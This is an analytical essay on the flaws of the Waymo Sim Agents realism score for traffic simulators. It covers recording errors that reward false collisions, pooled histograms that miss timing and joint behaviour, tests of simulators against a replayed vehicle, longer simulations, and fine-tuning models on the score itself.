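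Even the order of the first two is uncertain. Ahmadi and colleagues gave every model full marks for red lights, because older entries have no red-light score. Lu and colleagues list TrajTok at 0.7852, which is 0.0009 lower than Ahmadi and colleagues' figure. If RLFTSim's score fell by the same amount, it would be about 0.7858, level with SMART-R1.

Both leading models were also trained with the realism score as their reward. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the top results may have levelled off partly because of faults in the score, and that simulators may still be improving.

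### What a gain of 0.01 can mean

Cornelisse (2025), in *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*, says it is hard to tell how much better a score of 0.78 is than 0.76. The statistical part of the question is fairly clear. Ahmadi and colleagues give a standard error of about 0.0003 for a score on the full validation set, so a gain of 0.01 is about 30 times the error and can't be luck. A gap of 0.0005 between two leading models could be luck, and ruling that out would require comparing them scene by scene.

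The standard error is much larger on small sets of scenes. A standard error of 0.0003 over some 44,000 scenes implies that scores for individual scenes have a standard deviation of about 0.07. On a selection of 229 scenes, like the one Emerge Lab offers, the standard error would be nearly 0.005, so a gain of 0.01 would be only about two standard errors.

A real gain in score can also come from something other than a better idea. Ahmadi and colleagues retrained the smallest SMART model and scored 0.7824, compared with 0.7755 for the original entry. This gain of 0.007 is larger than the 0.004 that their reinforcement learning then added, though it may be partly due to the 2025 change in time-to-collision.

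Mixing versions of the score can reverse a ranking. Lu and colleagues rank CNeVA above TrafficBots V1.5 by comparing CNeVA's 2025 score of 0.7145 with TrafficBots V1.5's 2024 score of 0.6988. Ahmadi and colleagues convert the TrafficBots V1.5 score to the 2025 weights and get 0.7167, which would put it just above CNeVA.

A leading entry would have to change its behaviour a lot to gain 0.01. If the gain came from collisions alone, the share of rollouts that wrongly contain a collision would have to fall by four percentage points. SMART-R1's collision score is already 0.9709, so removing every remaining error would add only 0.007 to its overall score. The copy scores 0.8330 in Lu and colleagues' table, about 0.047 above the leaders, and part of that gap comes from uncertainty that no model could remove. A gain of 0.01 would close at least a fifth of the gap.

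But the copy's score depends on the scenes, and it already differs by 0.012 between Cornelisse's and Emerge Lab's cleaned selections. A team that reports 0.01 more than a rival on its own selection may just have chosen scenes where higher scores are possible.

Small gaps in the score can also hide differences that matter to a developer. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, SMART scores 0.7630 and CAT-K 0.7647, while their collision rates are 5.5% and 4.7%. Reducing collisions by 0.8 percentage points adds about 0.002 to the total score, so the difference in collisions alone could account for the whole gap. When the researchers counted every moving agent in the scene instead of only those the benchmark scores, SMART had the lower collision rate, at 3.13% against CAT-K's 3.41%.

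## What happens when the recorded drives contain errors?

A simulator gets a higher realism score when it makes the recorded behaviour more probable, even where the recording is wrong. If the tracking software places a pedestrian 20 centimetres too close to a parked van, their bounding boxes overlap, and a simulator scores higher on that pedestrian by having them walk into the van. The effect on the score depends on how often these false overlaps occur, and the published counts differ widely.

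### How often recorded drivers seem to crash

In 5,000 random scenes from the WOMD training set, Cornelisse found at least one collision in 4.2% of the recorded tracks counted and at least one road departure in 16.3%. The count covers only the agents that the dataset lists as prediction targets, usually two to eight per scene. Cornelisse followed the dataset's guidance in using these tracks, because they are less noisy, and expects more false events among the other agents.

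A scene lasts nine seconds, so if 4.2% of tracks really contained a collision, each road user would hit something about every three and a half minutes. Nearly all of these collisions must therefore be errors.

The departures are harder to interpret because the 16.3% probably includes both errors and ordinary behaviour, such as turning into a car park or walking on the pavement.

*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports fewer collisions. In 4,096 recorded Waymo scenes, 0.22% of agents collide and 7.47% of scenes contain a collision. The count includes all agents, many of them parked, and positions are compared only every half second, so it misses brief overlaps. By the same method, 13.62% of nuPlan scenes contain a collision, so Waymo's data are cleaner.

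A third figure comes from a team that entered Waymo's 2025 Scenario Generation Challenge. Fauth, Nguyen and colleagues, in *SHRED*, scored the recordings of 430 validation scenes against themselves, and the recordings got only 0.921 for collisions. That contest pools all the agents in a scene, so if a share $s$ of them collide, the highest possible score is

$$\exp\big(s\ln s+(1-s)\ln(1-s)\big),$$

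which equals 0.921 when $s$ is about 1.6%. If the share varies between scenes, as it must, the average has to be higher than that to produce the same score. So by Waymo's own evaluator at least 1.6% of agents collide in the average recorded scene.

| Source | Scenes | Agents counted | Share with a recorded collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse | 5,000 training | listed prediction targets | 4.2% |
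| Fauth and colleagues | 430 validation | all | at least 1.6% (derived from the score) |
| Li and colleagues | 4,096 | all, at half-second steps | 0.22% |

Researchers who compare event rates with the leaderboard can easily overlook these errors. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) compares its agents' collision and off-road rates with those of the top WOSAC entries, assuming that human road users almost never collide or leave the road. People do rarely collide or leave the road, but errors in their recorded tracks make these events appear more often.

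### Where the false collisions come from

*trajdata* (2023), which describes a software library for reading many driving datasets in one format, says that recorded collisions typically indicate errors in the bounding boxes. However, a pedestrian's box can also overlap a car's when the person is getting in or out. Off-road driving has more possible causes, including wrong box sizes, gaps in the map and drivers actually cutting a corner.

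Fauth and colleagues often found collisions in the recordings that were caused by sensor noise or by the software detecting a pedestrian inside a vehicle. They conclude that the recorded collisions are probably all noise.

Ettinger and colleagues, who made the dataset, had three more people label five recordings independently, and found that the boxes from Waymo's offboard system were about as accurate as the human ones. But a small average error can still make road users who are close together appear to collide, and a phantom pedestrian inside a car has no true box to compare it with.

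### Colliding on purpose

Fauth found that the number of collisions in a recorded scene rises strongly with the number of pedestrians. Based on this finding, the Tübingen team's program made every second pedestrian collide in scenes with more than four pedestrians.

The team had noticed that their rule-based IDM cars got a lower interaction score than cars that drove straight at constant speed (0.705 against 0.719), because the IDM cars had fewer collisions than the recordings. Forcing the pedestrians to collide raised the interaction score from 0.705 to 0.723 and the total from 0.609 to 0.617. The interaction group has a weight of 0.45, and 0.45 × 0.018 ≈ 0.008, so the higher interaction score accounts for the whole gain in the total.

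The team came third with 0.6185 on the test set and would have done so without the trick, since the next entry scored 0.6030. The trick still shows clearly that a simulation's realism score can rise as the simulation becomes less like real traffic.

It works because of how this contest pools agents. Suppose 5 of the 50 agents in a recorded scene collide and the pseudocount is 0.001. The table compares a simulator with no collisions to one that makes five randomly chosen agents collide in each rollout.

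| Simulator | Scenario Generation (one histogram per scene) | Sim Agents (one histogram per agent) |
|---|---|---|
| No collisions | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Five random agents collide | 0.72 | 0.82 |

In the Scenario Generation Challenge, the simulator only has to get the share of colliding agents right, and it is penalised heavily if none collide. In the Sim Agents challenge, forcing an agent to collide helps only if that agent is more likely than not to collide in the recording. An entrant who forces collisions at random loses points, so the exploit doesn't carry over directly. A model that can identify the agents likely to collide in the recording would still gain, for instance by detecting boxes that already overlap in the first second.

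Wang and colleagues describe a scene in the Sim Agents data where observation noise makes a recorded car touch the road boundary. Their pre-trained model leaves the road in 6.7% of cases, and their safer model, tuned by reinforcement learning, does so in 0.5%. Yet the safer model scores 0.550 and the pre-trained model 0.700. The safer model's off-road component is 0.595 lower, which at a weight of 0.25 accounts for 0.149 of the 0.150 difference. They expected Waymo to revise the scoring in 2025, but Waymo's changes that year don't address this problem.

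Errors in the data don't always explain why a careful driver scores badly, though. Wang and colleagues tried two other reinforcement learning methods that also cut collisions and departures, but realism scores fell from 0.724 to 0.694 and 0.703. Those models had become over-cautious and drove in much the same way in every rollout. Similarly, in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, the agents that learned without human data lost most of their points on speed, acceleration and distance to others, not on the flags.

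### A copy that never crashes

Cornelisse tested directly how the errors affect scores, again on 5,000 random training scenes. One agent copied the recorded tracks exactly. A second copied the same tracks, but Cornelisse set all of its collision and off-road flags to zero, so it was scored as if it never collided or left the road. The second agent scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. Cornelisse compares that with 0.82 for the exact copy.

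The event rates explain only half of that gap. An agent whose recording contains an event loses almost the whole of that component when its copy never has one. With weights of 0.25, the expected loss is

$$0.25\times0.042+0.25\times0.163\approx0.051,$$

and the gap is 0.10.

Part of the remaining gap could come from the choice of scenes, because the 0.82 was measured on scenes without recorded errors rather than on these 5,000. But the copies' scores on other selections of scenes range only from 0.820 to 0.833, and the ordinary copy would have to score about 0.77 on these scenes to account for the gap. Weighting could also contribute, because an error lowers the score more in a scene with few scored agents.

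The likeliest explanation, I would argue from the numbers alone, is a difference in which agents were counted.

Cornelisse's event rates cover only the listed agents, and a score that also covered others would drop further. In the training scenes that Fauth and colleagues analysed, about 40% of all objects were off the road, many of them parked cars and pedestrians. At that rate, the off-road flag alone would lower the score by 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10.

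The 0.72 also looks worse for the benchmark than it is, because Cornelisse changed the flags without moving the cars. Waymo's evaluator computes the flags from the uploaded positions, so it would still flag a car standing in a car park as off the road, and nobody could submit this agent. This objection is weaker for collisions, since moving one box by a few centimetres is often enough to separate two that overlap.

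This also explains how ordinary entries outscore an agent that never leaves the road or collides. If 16.3% of the scored test tracks contain a road departure, an agent that never left the road would score about 0.84 for road departure, while the leading model, SMART-R1, scores 0.9554. In that case the leaders must be reproducing most of the recorded departures, which is easy when the agent is already off the road in the first second. For collisions, SMART-R1 scores 0.9709, while an agent that never collided would score about 0.958 if the test recordings have the same 4.2% error rate as the training scenes. That would mean the model has learned to reproduce some of the false collisions, as Cornelisse suspects, although the 4.2% was measured with different software.

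### Robotaxis filmed from a helicopter

Anyone can find false collisions in the data, but checking whether smoothing removed real behaviour takes an independent recording. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) made one for *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling*. In January 2023 they followed driverless taxis around Phoenix and Chandler, Arizona, in a helicopter with an 8K camera, and extracted the tracks of the taxis and surrounding traffic from the video.

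These tracks have errors too. To measure them, the team marked 40 points along a 2.2-kilometre stretch of road, noted by eye when vehicles passed each one, and compared 60 distances with those from the tracking software. The error along the road had a standard deviation of about 1.1 metres.

They then corrected for this error with simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX). They added artificial error to the Phoenix tracks, first with the same variance as the measured error and then with twice that variance, and recalculated the difference from WOMD each time. A curve through the original result and these two, extended back to zero error, estimates the corrected difference. If the three results were 1.00, 1.20 and 1.36, for example, the corrected difference would be 3 × 1.00 − 3 × 1.20 + 1.36 = 0.76.

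The team first compared discharge headways, the times between successive vehicles leaving a queue when the light turns green. They read these off the video frame by frame, so the headways needed no correction. The Phoenix headways didn't differ significantly from those in WOMD when human drivers followed human drivers, but they did when robotaxis followed human drivers. The robotaxi headways in Phoenix were about 2 seconds, shorter than any in WOMD, though this result is based on seven robotaxis.

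With few Phoenix queues to go on, the team compared WOMD's human drivers with a 2005 study of three American junctions.

| Place in the queue | Mean headway, 2005 study | Mean headway, WOMD |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 2.31 s | 2.89 s |
| 3rd | 2.11 s | 2.49 s |
| 4th | 1.99 s | 2.15 s |
| 5th | 1.89 s | 2.17 s |
| 6th | 1.86 s | 2.21 s |

WOMD's headways are longer at every position. Smoothing could be the cause, but the drivers and junctions also differ, and the two sets of recordings were made many years apart.

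The second test compared vehicles braking to a stop behind another vehicle, using 38 episodes from Phoenix and 775 from WOMD. The team measured how much each pair of episodes differed in gap, speed and relative speed, after stretching them in time so that a slightly later reaction didn't count as a difference. Even after the correction, Phoenix episodes differed more from WOMD episodes than WOMD episodes did from one another. The difference was never as large in 5,000 random reshufflings of the pairs. However, the reshuffling treats the 29,450 cross-dataset pairs as separate observations when they come from only 38 Phoenix episodes, so the evidence is weaker than this result suggests. A similar test on 13 lane changes gave the same result with less certainty.

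Zhang and colleagues conclude that WOMD has too few short headways and sharp decelerations, and that models fitted to it will understate how variable driving is. They argue that offline smoothing suppresses sudden events such as hard braking and stop-and-go movement in queues. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that their data can't show smoothing is the cause. The Phoenix recordings are newer than WOMD's, come from one area and show robotaxis running later software, so these differences could also matter. The study is even weaker evidence about simulated human drivers, because its braking and lane-change tests were on robotaxis.

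If the smoothing does soften hard braking, the benchmark penalises simulators that reproduce the true braking. When a driver braked at 6 m/s² but the recording shows 4 m/s², the recorded value falls into a different histogram bin, and a simulated driver who brakes at 6 m/s² no longer matches the recording.

Zhang and colleagues also cite a finding that 71.7% of the traffic-signal states in the raw data are unknown or missing. This matters for the red-light component, because an evaluator can't tell whether a car ran a red light if the light's colour wasn't recorded.

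### Is it wrong to reward crashes?

Montali and colleagues designed the score to reward similarity to real traffic rather than safety, and Cornelisse accepts that this was their aim. Real drivers occasionally crash, and according to *trajdata*, even the carefully filmed INTERACTION dataset contains a minor accident.

This is a good reason to score real collisions, but not false ones. A phantom pedestrian inside a car is a recording error, not rare behaviour that a simulator should reproduce. If almost all recorded collisions are false, we can learn very little from the collision component about whether simulated traffic crashes as often as real traffic does.

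Cornelisse would take safety out of the realism score and make collisions and departures hard constraints for ordinary driving. That would remove the reward for copying errors, but it would also penalise a simulator for reproducing the real crashes that Montali and colleagues want to keep.

### Cleaning the data

Fauth recommends discarding scenes with recorded collisions, or removing the agents involved. (The proposal to relabel parked cars deals with departures.) Discarding scenes is simple and leaves the remaining traffic intact, but it could remove a lot of data. If each scene has five scored agents and errors occur independently at Cornelisse's rates, collisions would affect 19% of scenes and departures 59%. Real errors cluster, so the true figures are lower. The remaining scenes would also be unrepresentative, with fewer pedestrians and car parks.

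Removing the affected agents keeps more scenes than discarding whole scenes, and it is harmless if the agent never existed. But if the agent is a real pedestrian whose box is too wide, removing them leaves a car that brakes for no apparent reason. Keeping such agents in the simulation and skipping only their collision component would avoid this. Either way, once no scored agent collides in the recording, the collision score becomes one minus the simulated collision rate, so it measures only how often simulated agents collide.

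Another remedy is to score only agents that move, as *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* does when it counts abnormal events. This excludes parked cars whose labels depend on the kerb's position to within a few centimetres. But it still scores a phantom pedestrian inside a moving car, because the pedestrian moves with the car, and a driver who crosses a mapped road edge to enter a car park. It also adds agents outside the official selection, which favours long, well-tracked recordings. Wang and colleagues found the tracks of those other agents too noisy to train on.

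Recording from above would prevent many of the errors. In *trajdata*'s comparison, the drone-filmed INTERACTION dataset has vehicle collision and off-road rates orders of magnitude lower than those of the other datasets.

Entrants can clean their training data, but Fauth's warning about the parked-car labels applies here too, and the test data would need the same cleaning. Only Waymo can clean the test data, because it keeps the test futures private, and doing so would create a fifth version of the score. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, it is holding no formal challenges in 2026, though the leaderboards remain open.

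## Which differences in behaviour does the score miss?

Even with perfect recordings, some very different kinds of traffic would get the same realism score. Cornelisse demonstrated this for collisions, using scenes without recorded collisions or road departures, where a copy of the recorded drives scores 0.82. Cornelisse switched on collision flags in the copy, either once in each of a growing number of rollouts or at a growing number of time steps in a single rollout.

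The total score fell 30% to 0.57 when each of the 32 rollouts contained one collision, but it barely changed when one rollout had a collision at every step.

### Thirty-two short collisions or one long one

The collision flag has one value per rollout, so only the first collision in a rollout matters. With collisions weighted at 0.25 and $k$ of the 32 rollouts affected, the total for the altered copy is about

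$$0.82-0.25\times\frac{k}{32}.$$

| Collisions added for every agent | Rollouts affected | Collision component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| One step of one rollout | 1 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| All 80 steps of one rollout | 1 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| One step in each of 8 rollouts | 8 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| One step in each of 32 rollouts | 32 | 0.00 | 0.57 |

Eighty steps of collision in one rollout cost 0.008, while 32 steps spread over all the rollouts cost 0.25.

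As in the flawless-copy experiment, Cornelisse changed the flags and left the cars where they were. A real overlap lasting eight seconds would also change the distance to the nearest road user, but only in one rollout, which contributes 1/32 of the values in that histogram. This would typically lower the score by another 0.003, so the result would hardly change.

There is a good argument for treating crashes as yes or no, because the benchmark doesn't simulate impacts. The time that two boxes overlap depends on how the model moves cars that should already have stopped, so counting those steps would mostly measure something that doesn't happen on a real road. Developers testing driving software also learn little from a run after its first crash. The flag is a reasonable measure of how often crashes happen, but the evaluator has no good measure of how bad they are.

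The score also doesn't reflect whether collisions happen in the same rollout, because the evaluator scores each agent separately. Suppose two simulators each produce 32 rollouts of a scene with eight scored cars. In the first, all eight cars pile up in one rollout and no other rollout has a crash. In the second, each car hits a parked van in a different rollout. Each car collides in one of 32 rollouts in both simulators, so the collision scores are identical. But collisions would spoil 3% of a developer's test runs with the first simulator and 25% with the second.

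### The right manoeuvre at the wrong moment

Speeds, accelerations and distances have a value at every step, but the evaluator pools these values over the eight seconds, so their order does not affect the score.

Suppose a recorded car drives at 12 m/s along a straight street. It cruises for four seconds, slows to 6 m/s over the next two seconds for a speed hump, and returns to 12 m/s over the last two. The simulated car slows down and speeds up in the same way during the first four seconds, then cruises for the last four. It brakes 48 metres too early and takes the hump at 12 m/s (43 km/h). The pooled speeds and accelerations still match the recorded ones, the car's distance from the kerb never changes, and there are no other road users nearby. If all 32 rollouts look like this, the simulated car scores as well as a perfect copy.

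The order of events doesn't affect the flags either. Cornelisse points out that if a labelling error produces one collision early in the recording, an agent that collides at every step scores higher than one that never collides.

Montali and colleagues pooled the values so that agents would not have to repeat each manoeuvre at the same instant, and the problem they wanted to avoid is real. Suppose the evaluator used a separate histogram for each step. A recorded driver sets off from a green light about a second earlier than the simulated driver does in any of the 32 rollouts, so that for ten steps the recorded speed is in a bin that no rollout occupies at that moment. A histogram for a single step has only 32 values, so with a pseudocount of 0.1 an empty bin gets a probability of about 0.003. Those ten steps alone would limit the car's speed score to

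$$\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{10}{80}\ln 0.003\Big)\approx 0.48.$$

No simulator can predict how quickly a particular road user will react, so the score would heavily penalise a harmless difference in reaction time. Pooling removes this penalty.

Between these two extremes, the evaluator could build one histogram for every two seconds, each with 640 values. The car that ignored the hump would then lose points, but so would a driver who reacted a little late, whenever the delay moved a manoeuvre into the next window. The deeper problem is grouping the values by time, because a car should slow down at the hump whether it gets there after three seconds or six. Checking this would require comparing the car's speed with its position.

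### The right speeds with the wrong gaps

The same problem affects any two measurements that depend on each other, because the evaluator builds a separate histogram for each one.

Suppose a recorded car follows another for eight seconds, half the time in slow traffic at 4 m/s with a gap of 6 metres, and half at 12 m/s with a gap of 20 metres. A simulated car has the same two speeds and gaps, but it keeps the 20-metre gap at 4 m/s and the 6-metre gap at 12 m/s. The table ignores the short transitions between the two states.

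| | Speed at 6 m gap | Speed at 20 m gap | Time to cover each gap | Speed score | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the recorded car | 4 m/s | 12 m/s | 1.5 s and 1.7 s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Simulated car | 12 m/s | 4 m/s | 0.5 s and 5 s | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The simulated driver tailgates at high speed and drives slowly when the road ahead is clear. Both cars get the highest speed and distance scores that the recording allows. Time-to-collision doesn't distinguish them either, because the gap is constant in each state, so every value is at the 5-second cap.

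A joint histogram of speed and gap, with ten bins for each measurement and therefore 100 cells, would show the difference. A copy of the recording would put half of its values in each of the two correct cells. The tailgater would put none in either, so the recorded combinations would have a likelihood of about 0.00004 under its histogram.

A joint histogram of all ten measurements is impossible because, with the 2025 bins, it would have about 106 million cells, and each agent supplies only 2,560 values. Montali and colleagues split the future into separate measurements partly to avoid this problem and partly to show researchers which kinds of error a model makes. Pairing a few measurements would still be practical. Pairing speed with gap would detect tailgating, and pairing speed with turning rate would detect impossibly tight turns that the separate kinematic measurements miss. However,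 each extra pair would add many empty cells, which can lower the score.

*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* describes a scene in which the score rewards behaviour that doesn't fit the situation. A recorded car slows down, probably for something ahead that the recording vehicle couldn't see, and its track ends after about four seconds. CAT-K, the fine-tuned version of SMART, also slows the car down, then stops it in the middle of the road with nothing in front of it. Another simulator, CRAFT, keeps the car moving at a nearly constant speed. CAT-K scores 0.6120 and CRAFT scores 0.5103.

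The researchers chose this scene to support their argument, and the score is partly defensible here. Real drivers do brake for things that a recording vehicle can't see, so a realistic simulator should sometimes produce braking with no visible cause. But the simulated car's surroundings contain only what the simulator puts there, and nothing in this scene justifies the stop. A developer testing software that drives behind that car would be testing it against a driver who stops for no reason.

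### When the tested vehicle goes its own way

A model that moves every road user, including the tested vehicle, can make them cooperate in ways that a developer's driving software will not. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by simulating 4,393 validation scenes, a tenth of the full set, twice each. In the first simulation, the model moved everyone. In the second, the tested vehicle replayed its recorded path and the model moved everyone else. In one scene, the tested vehicle drove through a junction without slowing when the model controlled it. In the replay, it stopped as the light turned yellow, and the simulated car behind failed to react and ran into it.

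The researchers compared the realism scores of the two versions scene by scene, once with the tested vehicle among the scored agents and once without it. Including it gives the replay version an advantage, because that vehicle matches the recording exactly, but leaving it out can hide a collision with it. They counted a scene as a failure if the score dropped by more than 0.05 in either comparison. That was the leaderboard gap between the best model and TrafficBots V1.5, one of the models in the test.

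| Model | Realism score | Scenes that fail |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP has a higher realism score than TrafficBots V1.5 but fails in more than twice as many scenes. A developer who chose by the score would get the simulator that is worse at handling a vehicle it doesn't control.

Two sets of 32 rollouts differ by chance even if nothing else changes, but SMART's 0.6% suggests that chance alone rarely produces a drop of 0.05. For TrafficBots V1.5, the score for the other agents alone fell by more than 0.05 in 7.6% of scenes and rose by more than that in 6.4%. Schofield and colleagues take the rises to mean that the model had been driving the tested vehicle badly and confusing the other agents. The scores could also have risen because the replayed path gives the model information about the real future, which makes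 the other drivers' recorded behaviour easier to match. With the tested vehicle included, the score fell in 11.9% of scenes, which is stronger evidence because a perfect match for one agent should have raised it.

The benchmark doesn't score some of the agents whose reactions matter most in a test of driving software, so it misses some failures. When Schofield and colleagues added the road users that human labellers had marked as affecting the tested vehicle's behaviour, the failure rate of TrafficBots V1.5 rose from 16.7% to 24.8%.

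SMART's result shows that it copes well with ordinary driving that it doesn't control, but not that it reacts well. Schofield and colleagues attribute the result to SMART's training, in which the model learned from recorded histories and never got used to controlling every agent. But replaying the recorded path is an easy test, because the tested vehicle really drove that path and the model probably expected something similar. In ReactSim-Bench, where the tested vehicle followed a new path chosen to cause conflict, SMART's collisions with it rose about elevenfold.

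Schofield and colleagues also tried a remedy they call control dropout. While training TrafficBots V1.5, they gave each agent a 10% chance of following its recorded path instead of the model's choices, so the model had to get used to road users it couldn't control. Its failure rate fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, but its realism score also fell slightly, from 0.662 to 0.655, so a team that looked only at the leaderboard would have rejected the change.

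### Longer than eight seconds

Many tests of driving software need more than eight seconds, and an eight-second score is weak evidence of what happens later. Suppose two simulators each give a car a 4% chance of colliding within eight seconds, so they have the same expected collision score. The risk per second is constant in the first simulator but grows in proportion to the time elapsed in the second, because small errors accumulate. After 31 seconds, about 15% of the cars in the first simulator have collided, compared with 46% in the second.

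Errors accumulate in real models. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, CAT-K's agents behave abnormally more and more often as a simulation goes on. Accumulating errors may also partly explain why TrafficBots V1.5, which outscores the rule-based simulator SUMO over eight seconds, crashed much more often in Liang's one-minute runs.

The benchmark adds no new agents during a simulation, which matters little over eight seconds. Over half a minute, though, a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 300 metres and leaves most of its original neighbours behind, so the road around it empties unless the simulator adds new ones.

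In *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026) simulated 31.1 seconds of traffic with each of four models. SMART and CAT-K keep the original agents, while InfGen and their own model, RosettaSim, add new ones. No recording lasts long enough to compare agent by agent, so they compared each stretch of simulated traffic with similar recorded stretches. They scored behaviour with measurements like Waymo's, and traffic flow by counting the agents that entered and left.

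| Model | Adds new agents | Interaction | Behaviour overall | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | no | 0.8280 | 0.7602 | 0.7175 |
| CAT-K | no | 0.8256 | 0.7581 | 0.7191 |
| RosettaSim | yes | 0.7663 | 0.7414 | 0.7846 |
| InfGen | yes | 0.7445 | 0.6973 | 0.7637 |

The two models that add no agents have the best interaction scores. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to thinner traffic, which offers fewer chances to collide. The effect can be large, because going from 20 cars to 10 cuts the number of pairs that might conflict from 190 to 45.

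This explanation favours their own model. A simulator that adds cars too close to others or in their path would also have a low interaction score. On the eight-second benchmark, which RosettaSim entered with its arrivals switched off, its interaction score was 0.8105, almost the same as SMART's 0.8089 and CAT-K's 0.8106. RosettaSim therefore moves existing cars about as well as the other two, and its lower score in the long runs probably comes from the arrivals. We can't tell from the published figures how much is due to denser traffic and how much to badly placed cars. Either way, a high interaction score in a long simulation means little unless the amount of traffic is also realistic.

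### Training on the score itself

Since 2025, some of the leading entrants have used the realism score for training as well as testing. If the score misses some aspect of realism, this training may raise it without making the traffic more realistic. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether measurements they didn't train on also improve.

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* trains its model, SMART-R1, on the realism score. The model simulates a scene, and a program computes the score and subtracts 0.77, roughly the model's average. If the result is positive, training makes the choices that led to it more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. This stage comes between two rounds of ordinary training on recorded drives. According to the paper, training on the score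 pulls the model towards the metric, and the last round brings it back to the recorded distribution. The need for that last round implies that the metric doesn't fully capture the recorded distribution.

Ahmadi and colleagues, who trained RLFTSim, dealt with a weakness of this approach. One score for a whole set of rollouts doesn't reveal which of them helped. They therefore recompute the score with each rollout left out in turn, and the reward for rollout $i$ is

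$$r_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}S_{-j}-S_{-i},$$

where $S_{-i}$ is the score without rollout $i$ and $N$ is the number of rollouts. Suppose there are four rollouts, and the scores without each of them are 0.76, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.77. The average is 0.77, so the first rollout earns +0.01, because the score drops without it. The second earns −0.01 and the other two earn nothing.

The reward depends only on what a rollout contributes to the set's score. A rollout that does something plausible but different from the others can earn a reward, so training encourages variety. But a rollout with a crash can also earn a reward if the recording contains a false collision.

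In this research, the metric usually reported but not trained on is minADE, the displacement error of the closest rollout (lower is better).

| Comparison | Realism score | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| SMART-R1 against ordinary fine-tuning, test set | 0.7846 → 0.7858 | 1.3065 → 1.2885 m |
| SMART-R1 before and after the score-training stage, 2% of validation set | 0.7734 → 0.7740 | 1.3982 → 1.4216 m |
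| RLFTSim against its starting model, full validation set | 0.7804 → 0.7830 | 1.3016 → 1.3150 m |

The realism score improves in all three rows, while minADE improves in one and gets worse in two. The middle row is the weakest evidence, since 2% of the validation set is fewer than 900 scenes and the score improves by only 0.0006. In the same small test, replacing the score-training stage with a second round of ordinary training gave a minADE of 1.4188, so the score training may not have made minADE worse.

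The RLFTSim result is firmer. Its gain of 0.0026 is about eight times the standard error of a single score, and the increase in minADE is a little over twice the standard error of the difference if the two measurements are treated as independent. However, minADE also got worse with every other reward that Ahmadi and colleagues tried. When minADE itself was the reward, it rose to 1.3202, which is higher than after training on the realism score. The small increase therefore seems to be a side effect of this kind of fine-tuning rather than of the realism score in particular.

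minADE is a poor judge anyway, since it ignores 31 of the 32 rollouts. SMART-R1's component scores show better where its gain comes from. Of the 0.0012 that it gains over ordinary fine-tuning on the test set, about 60% comes from the road-departure component, which rises from 0.9524 to 0.9554. Its distance to the nearest road user gets slightly worse. The researchers present the gain in road departures as an improvement in safety, but a model can also raise this component by leaving the road where the recording does.

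Crash rates among agents that the benchmark doesn't score would be a better check. The all-agent rates in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* don't cover SMART-R1 or RLFTSim, but they do cover R1Sim, which was trained by reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards instead of the realism score. R1Sim had departures in fewer scenes than SMART (16.3% compared with 19.1%), but more of its moving agents collided (3.36% compared with 3.13%). So reinforcement learning that improves one kind of behaviour doesn't necessarily improve another.

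The same paper also reports a nearly opposite experiment. Its method, CRAFT, leaves a finished simulator unchanged and adds a second network that judges each possible next movement. This network is trained to recognise collisions, road departures, traffic-light violations, pointless stops, wrong-way driving and jitter, and steers the simulator away from them. Applied to CAT-K, CRAFT lowered the realism score but brought every event rate in the table closer to the rate in the recorded drives.

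| | Recorded drives | CAT-K | CAT-K with CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving agents that collide | 0.56% | 3.41% | 2.46% |
| Scenes with a collision | 5.2% | 15.7% | 10.8% |
| Scenes with a road departure | 14.4% | 19.5% | 16.6% |
| Scenes with a traffic-light violation | 20.7% | 36.5% | 26.6% |
| Realism score | – | 0.7647 | 0.7189 |

CRAFT's network learned from the same kinds of events that the table counts, so this improvement is no more independent than a higher score from a model trained on that score. Measurements that CRAFT wasn't trained on gave mixed results. Across all moving agents, the distributions of speed and turning rate came closer to the recorded ones, but the distribution of distances to the nearest agent moved further from the recorded one.

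The researchers argue that the lower realism score reflects a trade-off between matching the recording and behaving sensibly, rather than simply a worse simulation. Their own displacement figures suggest that the lower score is partly deserved. CAT-K's 32 rollouts are on average 3.88 metres from the recorded path, and the closest is 1.99 metres away, so they vary a lot. CRAFT's average is 3.55 metres and its closest is 3.34 metres, so its rollouts are nearly all the same distance from the recording and probably much alike. Real drivers are more varied than that, and a measure of realism should penalise the lost variety. The drop of 0.046 therefore combines a fair penalty for sameness with an unfair one for not copying pointless stops, and the published figures don't show how large each part is.

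## What do other ways of using the same measurements add?

### Counting crashes directly

Researchers can report how often collisions and road departures happen instead of turning them into likelihoods. A figure like "2% of agents collided" is easier to understand than a realism score.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* evaluates agents that learned by practising against copies of themselves. Training rewarded them for reaching a goal and penalised collisions and road departures. In 10,000 scenes not used in training, 0.44% of the agents collided, 0.31% left the road and 99.81% reached their goals. The paper reports collision rates of 5–6% and off-road rates of 6–12% for two leading 2024 WOSAC entries, BehaviorGPT and VBD, and concludes that self-play cuts both rates at least 15-fold.

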